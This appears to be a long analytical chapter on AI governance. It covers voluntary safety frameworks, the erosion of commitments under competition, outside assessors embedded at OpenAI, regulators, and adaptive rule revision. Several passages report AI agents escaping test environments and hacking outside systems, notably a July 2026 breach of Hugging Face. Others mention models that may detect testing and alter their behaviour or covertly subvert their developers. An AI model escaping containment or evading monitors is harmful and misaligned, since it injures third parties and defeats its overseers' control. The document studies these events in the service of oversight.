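On 15 April 2025, OpenAI changed the conditions for releasing its models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after it had added safeguards. OpenAI (2025) repeated this rule in a February update for the Paris summit. The April version instead required models with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system with weaker protections.

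OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attached four conditions to the clause. The company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full *Preparedness Framework* justifies the clause on the grounds that a rival's dangerous release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

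Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on a hypothetical 100-point scale, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 45 if it judged the added risk to be small. A third company with the same clause could then do the same. Both companies would have to stay above 40, so the least careful developer would determine how far they could lower their safeguards.

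The clause itself did not weaken any safeguard, but in the same revision OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has since published a separate document for its legal duties, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as discussed under adaptive governance.

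### How competition wears promises down

In little more than a year, three of the largest developers loosened a commitment and cited competition or the conduct of rivals. The argument that this will keep happening has four steps:

1. A safeguard costs time or money, so a rival without it can release a model sooner.
2. The company wrote the promise itself and can change it without asking a regulator, a customer or a competitor.
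3. It will therefore keep the promise only while doing so costs less than the damage to its reputation from dropping it.
4. Each company that drops a promise makes it less embarrassing for the next one to do the same.

Suppose that a delay costs a company $100 million a month and that breaking its promise would cost $150 million in lost customers and staff. It would accept a one-month delay to finish a filter, but not a six-month delay to secure its model weights. The company would keep a promise only when that cost less than breaking it, which is roughly the pattern at Anthropic. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because they need more expensive safeguards and are worth more to whoever releases them first.

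Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that companies may lower their standards without ever deciding to. They draw on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, people who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe, instead of others having to prove that it was safe. They argue that competition is shifting the burden of proof in the same way at AI companies, and that these companies define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

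Anthropic's rewrite fits this account only partly. The company made the change deliberately and explained it in public, whereas the engineers and managers who approved the *Challenger* launch had gradually come to accept the damage to the seals and sincerely believed the launch was safe. The longer testing interval and the amended footnote look more like gradual drift. Karnofsky says he wanted the rewrite mainly to correct design flaws. But Anthropic cites competition in the new policy as the reason for the change of approach, so competition was at least a large part of the cause.

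The argument is strong for expensive promises about the future but weaker for safeguards that already work, because removing them would save little and could cause a scandal.

### Do Not Track

While all of these companies changed documents, browser makers abandoned a technical component, the Do Not Track signal. When a user switched it on, the browser added a short line to every request it sent to a website, asking the site not to track the user.

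Developers devised the Do Not Track signal in 2009, and Firefox became the first browser to include it in 2011, according to SC Media. By 2018 all the major browsers offered it, as W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) records. W3C, the web's main standards body, had by then spent seven years on a specification, but it ended the work in January 2019 because there had not been "sufficient deployment". Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* show that Firefox removed the setting in version 135, released in early 2025.

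Wide installation in browsers did not protect the Do Not Track signal, because websites could ignore it, and those that earned money from tracking had good reason to. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final specification (Fielding and Singer, 2019), states that expressing a preference does not mean that every recipient will comply.

Mike O'Neill, an expert in the W3C working group, described how everyone involved was waiting for somebody else:

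- Websites ignored the signal because no regulator enforced it.
- Regulators would not enforce it because W3C had not made it a full standard.
- W3C held back because browsers had not properly built the part that let users make exceptions for particular sites.
- Browser makers would not build that part because websites ignored the signal.

A law could have broken this circle. O'Neill recalls that President Obama called on the industry to find a way for people to refuse tracking and said legislation would follow if it did not. Browsers added the signal, but no legislation followed.

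The specification also required browsers to leave the signal off until the user chose to send it, so that it would reflect the user's real preference. Strictly speaking, the signal was an option, and the default was to send nothing.

Arthur's model helps explain why Do Not Track was so easy to remove despite being widespread. In the model, an early lead becomes hard to reverse when each adopter makes the technology more useful to the next. While websites ignored Do Not Track, each additional browser that sent it did nothing for users of other browsers. Few sites depended on the signal, so removing it broke very little.

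Firefox now directs users to a similar signal, Global Privacy Control. The important difference is that some state laws require companies to recognise this one. IAPP's *Mozilla to embed Global Privacy Control in Firefox settings* (2023) lists six American states with such laws, including California and Texas.

The marks on AI-generated images could fail in the same way if AI companies kept attaching them and social networks kept ignoring them. California's rules make this less likely because from 2027 they apply to platforms as well as to the companies that attach the marks.

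### What the cases have in common

| Case | What changed | Who could act alone | Main cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Text about future safeguards | Anthropic | Lost trust | The safeguards already running |
| Anthropic's testing interval, 2024 | Procedure | Anthropic | Very little | Tests, with twice as long between them |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Text | Google | Public criticism | General principles |
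| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Text allowing weaker safeguards later | OpenAI | Public criticism | Its existing safeguards |
| Do Not Track in Firefox, 2025 | Component | Mozilla, for its own browser | The loss of a setting that some people used | A newer signal with legal backing |

These reversals refute the claim that voluntary commitments always become permanent. They can't show how often companies keep their promises, because journalists report broken promises far more readily than kept ones. Nobody has published a list of all such commitments and their outcomes. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, since they chose disasters with unusually full records.

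Safeguards may also seem more durable than written commitments partly because outsiders can't see changes to them as easily. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but a company could make a filter less strict without telling anyone. The evidence that Anthropic's safeguards survived comes mostly from Anthropic, and the safeguards had been running for only nine months when the company rewrote the policy.

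In every case in the table, one organisation could make the change alone. By the tests for lock-in, these commitments should be the easiest to reverse, so their reversal is weak evidence of how hard it would be to abandon a file format that AI companies, camera makers and newsrooms all rely on.

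## Who reviews commitments and defaults

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google its pledge on weapons, without needing anyone's permission. The claim's fourth premise, that practices become fixed before anyone with authority to change them has reviewed them, depends on what counts as a review. Three questions help to tell how much a review is worth:

- What may the reviewer see?
- Can the reviewer require a change?
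- Whom does the reviewer answer to?

Most people who review AI companies have better access than a restaurant critic, who sees only the plate and can only write about it, but they have no more authority. A food inspector, by contrast, answers to a public authority and can enter the kitchen and close the restaurant.

### Staff and boards

Employees see the most. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, evaluates risk levels and safeguards, but OpenAI explained before the Paris summit that the group only makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

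Anthropic shares its full risk reports with most of its staff, takes anonymous complaints about breaches of its framework, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The trust has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway. An extra check is sensible there because competition makes this argument tempting.

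Employees also depend on the company for their jobs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, reviewers are in a weak position if the company can fire them.

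OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with more authority. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, with the power to delay a release until the company addresses its safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later obtained 20 concessions in return for letting OpenAI restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), one requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The committee does fairly well on all three questions because it can see internal evidence, it can stop a launch, and officials outside the company have an agreement to enforce. Outsiders can't easily tell how often it uses its power.

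Under the Joint Commitment of September 2026, every signatory promises to set up a board committee of this kind by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether the promise has led to any. Consultants have already begun to advise on the subject. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) of EY, a firm that sells audits, urge directors to oversee AI more actively.

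### Assessors who come by invitation

OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. The terms of this access have limited what those groups can tell the public. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could take it into account.

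For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined companies as well as models. Participating developers shared their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their secrets could appear in the public report.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 strengthened the case for going further. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also points out that a model can do damage inside the company developing it before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and rules as on the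 model. Models may also notice that they are being tested and change their behavior.

Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that assessors examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. Assessors would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear route for raising disputes. GovAI argues that working on site would allow deeper access under tighter security.

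Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. Apollo warns that the scheme might achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if the developer ignores their findings when making decisions.

OpenAI published its own terms the same month. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies a similar delay. OpenAI therefore wrote much of the brief for its own reviewers.

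### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
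| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also publishes findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with public results on released models only |

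Following its own proposal, Apollo checks four claims made by OpenAI, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single logged attempt would refute that claim, but confirming it would require searching nearly everything the models had done. Narrow access therefore limits how much reassurance Apollo can give, even if it finds nothing wrong.

Depending on the task, assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

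Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

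OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right to explain its limits as essential. Outsiders can therefore learn that OpenAI withheld evidence, though not what the evidence was.

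**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, provides devices and desks, and approves the staff Transluce sends. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which requires OpenAI's agreement. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz describes its role as close to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

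**Disputes.** Transluce takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement because it lets Transluce give evidence to people who can delay a release, even though Transluce can't require OpenAI to change anything.

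On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported an early complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the Joint Commitment. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that the pilots do not meet Altman's September promise, which went further. The pilots are still an improvement on June, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications staff to publish.

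### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic's framework of February 2026 requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that meets the framework's definition of "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. If the company publishes nearly everything, it does not have to get this review, which is reasonable because anyone can then review the report.

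Anthropic must seek outside review only if a model is highly capable and the report on it is heavily redacted. Anthropic itself judges whether the model is highly capable, and any one of the chief executive, the scaling officer, the board and the trust can find that the report is heavily redacted. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a somewhat weaker model without outside review. It can still invite reviewers whenever it likes, and it has said that it wants to make outside review a regular practice.

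Once a review starts, the reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, assesses both its reasoning and Anthropic's choice of what to redact, and can publish criticism of anything except confidential details. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies.

The review's timing makes it less useful. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board gets the report, by which time the chief executive has normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

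About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures. The check does not cover results, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic completed every risk report on time even if all the reports were wrong about the risk.

### Government testers and regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, tests advanced models before release. It has technical staff, publishes its findings and gives away its testing software. But it depends on companies to give it access to their models. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

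The institute answers to ministers, who created it without legislation and can redirect it in the same way. Its remit changed twice in 15 months, and when it was renamed in February 2025, its focus narrowed to security and left out bias and discrimination. A government reviewer can therefore stop reviewing a default for political reasons, even if the default still affects people.

The European Commission has the powers that the British institute lacks, and on paper it is the only outside reviewer here with both wide access and the authority to require changes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model in the European market, or have the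 developer withdraw it. It can also impose fines up to the same maximum as for breaches of the marking rules. Companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

The Commission's powers may soon be tested. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption prevented the Commission from regulating such testing. If they are right, the Commission, the strongest regulator, could not regulate the stage of development that Apollo considers most important, and the invited assessors would be nearly the only outsiders able to see it.

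### Ratings on six dimensions

Rost's paper, published in April 2026, compares company commitments with other ways of governing AI. Rost takes six requirements from political theory and asks one question about each:

- *Legitimacy*: do those in charge justify their decisions publicly, in terms that the people affected could accept?
- *Accountability*: must they explain themselves to an independent body that can impose consequences?
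- *Corrigibility*: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- *Non-domination*: can the people affected effectively challenge decisions?
- *Subsidiarity*: do decisions happen at the most local level that works?
- *Institutional resilience*: does the arrangement keep working if one part fails?

Rost gives six arrangements a total of 36 ratings, each strong, adequate, strained or failing, based on published evidence. Four of the arrangements are shown here. The other two are sentencing software in American courts and international nuclear inspections.

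| | Company commitments | UK institute | EU AI Act | US rules for medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
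| Institutional resilience | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

Company commitments fail on four dimensions and do not reach "adequate" on any dimension. Rost attributes this to companies defining the risks, running the tests and interpreting the results themselves, which means that publishing more information does not give any outsider the power to act on it. American medical regulators, by contrast, can recall a device.

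The ratings are the judgements of the person who designed the framework. The corrigibility rating for company commitments looks too lenient. The test is whether outsiders have the authority to correct or halt a system. The British institute is rated "failing" because it has no such authority, but company commitments are rated "strained" because companies can correct themselves. Rost concedes that a reviewer could argue for "failing", which would bring the number of "failing" ratings to five.

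Six cases are also too few to show why commitments do badly. The commitments cover the most capable systems and have the weakest institutions, so, as Rost acknowledges, the sample can't show which of the two is responsible. If weak institutions are to blame, legislators can fix much of the problem by giving a regulator more power, but if the models' abilities are to blame, even a well-designed regulator may struggle because it won't be able to understand the systems it oversees.

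The paper also predates OpenAI's pilots, which would probably raise the accountability rating only a little. Outsiders now get more information and can question the company's staff, but nobody outside OpenAI gained the power to impose consequences.

### Capacity and secrecy

One serious reply companies have to demands for more outside review is that too few people can do it well. Anthropic describes its own plan for outside review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, favours outside assessment "where appropriate" and says its depth should depend partly on the assessor's qualifications.

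Outside testing can also cause accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external partners had reported models going beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the partners' test settings combined with the models' growing abilities. But OpenAI's own tests had led to the Hugging Face attack weeks earlier, so the incidents are a reason to improve containment everywhere, not to leave testing to the developers.

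The capacity problem affects technical review more than review of the choices behind a default. Few people have the skills to find hidden misbehaviour in a training run, but a reviewer deciding whether a filter should treat prostitution as a crime needs knowledge of local law, which a lawyer in Auckland has and an AI company may not.

The other reply is that secrecy can protect the public, since a precise description of a filter would help people evade it. That justifies keeping such details from the public, but not from every reviewer. Anthropic's terms for outside review and OpenAI's for Transluce both let a few people see more than they can publish, which is also how auditors and nuclear inspectors work. The harder problem is who decides what to redact. When the company decides alone, readers can't tell whether it removed something because it was a security risk or because it was embarrassing,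 so it is useful that Anthropic asks reviewers to judge its redactions.

### Who reviews the defaults themselves

Almost all of these arrangements concern dangerous capabilities and model behaviour. None of OpenAI's four pilots covers the marks on AI-generated images or the categories in a safety filter, although those are the choices most likely to spread as defaults. Anyone can read C2PA's specification, the MLCommons hazard list or the category descriptions in Llama Guard, but most readers have no authority to change them.

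| Default | Who can change it | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA's file format and trust list | C2PA | Mainly its member organisations |
| MLCommons hazard list | An MLCommons working group, by consensus | MLCommons and the group's participants |
| Categories in Llama Guard | Meta, or any developer for its own copy | Meta's management, or the developer's customers |
| Filter on a company's servers | The company | Its board, and regulators where a law applies |
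| Legal duty to mark images | Legislators | Voters and courts |

When OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, the existing members were Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis, Sony and Truepic. Amazon and Meta joined that September. All the members were American except the BBC, which is British, Publicis, which is French, and Sony, which is Japanese. The committee included a news publisher, the BBC, but no government and no group representing ordinary users.

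MLCommons is more open, since anyone can join the working group behind its hazard list. But open membership favours people whose employers pay them to attend. The civil society experts interviewed for the first draft gave advice, but that did not give them a say in the final list.

*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter prompted by climate standards for business, calls on standards bodies to stop any one interest from dominating, let non-industry representatives be chosen without industry involvement, help poorer participants take part, and show what they did with each group's comments. A steering committee made up largely of companies that sell AI products or tools for marking AI output would have trouble meeting the first demand.

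Giving governments formal votes would not solve this alone. Members from the Global South already have votes in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees say they often abstain. Besides a vote, a country needs people with the time and expertise to read the drafts.

For image marks, the fourth premise is false in Europe and California, where legislators examined marking before it became compulsory and changed what the companies had promised. It is closer to the truth in Kenya. A Nairobi newspaper can read the format's specification and apply to join C2PA, but neither the paper nor its government can require a change to the format. Kenya's parliament could regulate marks within the country, but C2PA would be free to ignore those rules.

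A reviewer may also have authority over an original document but not over its copies. MLCommons revised its hazard list, but a clinic in Kenya that installed Llama Guard would still get the older choices unless one of its own developers noticed and rewrote the template.

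## Adaptive governance and planned revision

MLCommons could have easily changed any category on its hazard list in April 2024, when hardly anyone had copied it. But it knew little then about how the list would work in Hindi or Arabic. Researchers are now finding out, but the older categories are in filters that MLCommons can't update. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

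Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer options they could easily correct, even if another option looked better at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies can mark pictures with format A, worth 10 points to its users, or format B, worth 9. There is an even chance that somebody will later invent a format worth 15. Switching from A would subtract 8 points, leaving its users with 7, so they would keep A. Switching from B would subtract 2, leaving its users with 13, so they would switch. A is therefore worth 10 whether or not the new format appears, while B is worth 11 on average, halfway between 9 and 13.

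The dilemma is mild for a company's own filters and more serious for shared file formats and numbers written into statutes, according to the earlier tests for lock-in.

### Rules that are meant to change

*Adaptive governance* means making rules with a plan for learning from their results and revising them. The idea owes much to *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), in which Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern examined how people manage fisheries, forests and water supplies. They argued that fixed rules tend to fail because they "place too much confidence in the current state of knowledge". Better arrangements provide trustworthy information, give people a way to settle conflicts, and are designed on the assumption that the rules will need to change.

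Dietz, Ostrom and Stern also wrote that a shared resource is easier to govern when people can monitor it cheaply, it changes at a moderate pace, and its users know one another and can exclude outsiders. A lobster fishery in Maine meets most of these conditions. AI development meets few of them, so the success of such fisheries is only weak evidence that the same approach would work for AI.

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied a more specific practice, *planned adaptation*, in which a regulator both revises its rules when new knowledge appears and takes steps to produce that knowledge. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), their survey of American environmental, health and safety rules, found few examples. One was how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for particles in the air.

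Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its limits for common pollutants every five years, in consultation with an independent scientific committee, with the first review due by the end of 1980. That schedule called for nine reviews of the particle limits by the end of 2020, but the EPA completed five. It left its limit for lead unchanged from 1978 to 2008, then cut it to a tenth of the old level. Campaigners had to sue to get that review finished, as they had for the particle review of 1997. Statutory review dates seem to work mainly when outsiders can sue the agency for missing them.

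The reviews led the EPA to lower the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre, set in 1997, to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The EPA also helped to produce the evidence. When industry challenged two studies behind the 1997 limit, the Health Effects Institute, which the agency and carmakers fund jointly, reanalysed the data and largely confirmed the results. Revision can also loosen a rule. The EPA relaxed its smog limit in 1979, and in November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down its 2024 fine-particle limit.

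### Review dates in current AI rules

Companies revise their own frameworks more often than legislators revise laws, and METR counts plans for updating among the frameworks' common elements. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI committed to reviewing the document at least once a year and "potentially" updating it. That version's change log lists twelve changes, one of which made emergency drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming. Outsiders can notice decisions like this from a change log, but if the text stays the same for a year, they can't tell from the log whether a review took place.

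California's SB 53 makes the same practice a legal duty. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", a term that DLA Piper (2025) notes the law doesn't define, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The duty began in January 2026, so a company that published its framework then need not complete its first yearly review until about the end of the year.

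SB 53 also provides for its own revision. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, so that "frontier model" continues to apply to models at the frontier. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to vote to change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

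The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for each signatory to assess its framework yearly and record what it changed and why. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the European code and SB 53, commits the company to an assessment at least every 12 months and to considering every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. Article 56 of the AI Act directs the EU's AI Office to encourage and facilitate revision of the code itself "as appropriate", but sets no deadline. The code was 17 months old in December 2026 and had apparently not been revised.

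Europe's compute threshold is easier to change than California's, at least legally. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the figure of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission can do this without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission has not used this power to change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵.

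Standards bodies work to slower schedules. ISO's members review each standard at least every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023, so its first review need not happen until 2028. Industry groups can move faster. C2PA released version 2.0 of its specification two years after version 1.0, and MLCommons replaced its draft hazard list within a year.

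| What can change | Scheduled review | Who decides | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | At least yearly | OpenAI's leadership | One full revision, and a second under way |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | At least yearly | Each company | First yearly reviews only now falling due |
| Definitions in SB 53 | Yearly recommendations | California's legislature | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
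| EU compute threshold | None, only "when necessary" | European Commission, subject to objections | Unchanged |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | At least every five years | ISO and IEC's national members | First review due by 2028 |

The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the subject changes. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 in one year (2^1.5) and about 180 in five (2^7.5). A compute threshold that legislators reconsidered every year would become noticeably outdated between reviews, and one on the EPA's five-year schedule would be useless well before its next review.

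These rules also meet only half of McCray, Oye and Petersen's definition. Most set a date for revision, but few arrange for anyone to produce the evidence needed for it. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, but it includes nothing like the research programme behind the American limits on airborne particles.

### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other companies' customers.

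OpenAI took about seven weeks to get from the first warning to announcing new rules:

- **27 June.** A security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- **July.** After the breach, OpenAI paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access.
- **7 August.** OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework.
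- **18 August.** OpenAI announced stricter safeguards and a rewrite of the framework.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its technical report on the breach.
- **1 September.** OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

The most important change is that stopping is now the default after an alert. In June, an evaluation continued unless staff decided to stop it. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are then expected to pause it unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies inside only one company, but it reverses the burden of proof, which engineers on the *Challenger* programme were unable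 to do.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computation that the monitored model uses to produce its output. OpenAI's closest monitoring had previously covered the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this did not include the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it.

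OpenAI made an expensive revision when it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued.

The old framework partly explains the pause. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped many Astra projects but let some continue in environments that met its new requirements, so whether it fully complied is debatable. Still, a voluntary rule that OpenAI wrote before it had any such model appears to have slowed its work and cost it money. This supports the first premise of the claim about permanence,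 that pledges change what companies do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes the contrast with Anthropic, which in February had dropped its general promise to pause and in August said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The framework's plan for its own revision worked less well. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. Sixteen months later, it had a model that might be at that level but had not updated the document. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 revision when it classified the model. OpenAI had been describing its new safeguards in blog posts rather than in the framework, and it set no date for finishing the rewrite.

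The yearly review also did not prepare staff for the alert in June. The first framework had called for safety drills, which OpenAI made a lower priority in 2025. Drills might not have changed the decision to let the evaluation continue, but they are meant for situations like this, when on-call staff must quickly judge an ambiguous alert.

Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. The leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them, although the board can reverse a decision. Sam Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the changes publicly, but the post announcing them is signed only "OpenAI". It is also unclear how many specialists were left to help. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI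 had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal document, has a stricter revision procedure than its Preparedness Framework. Material updates go before the board's Safety and Security Committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline.

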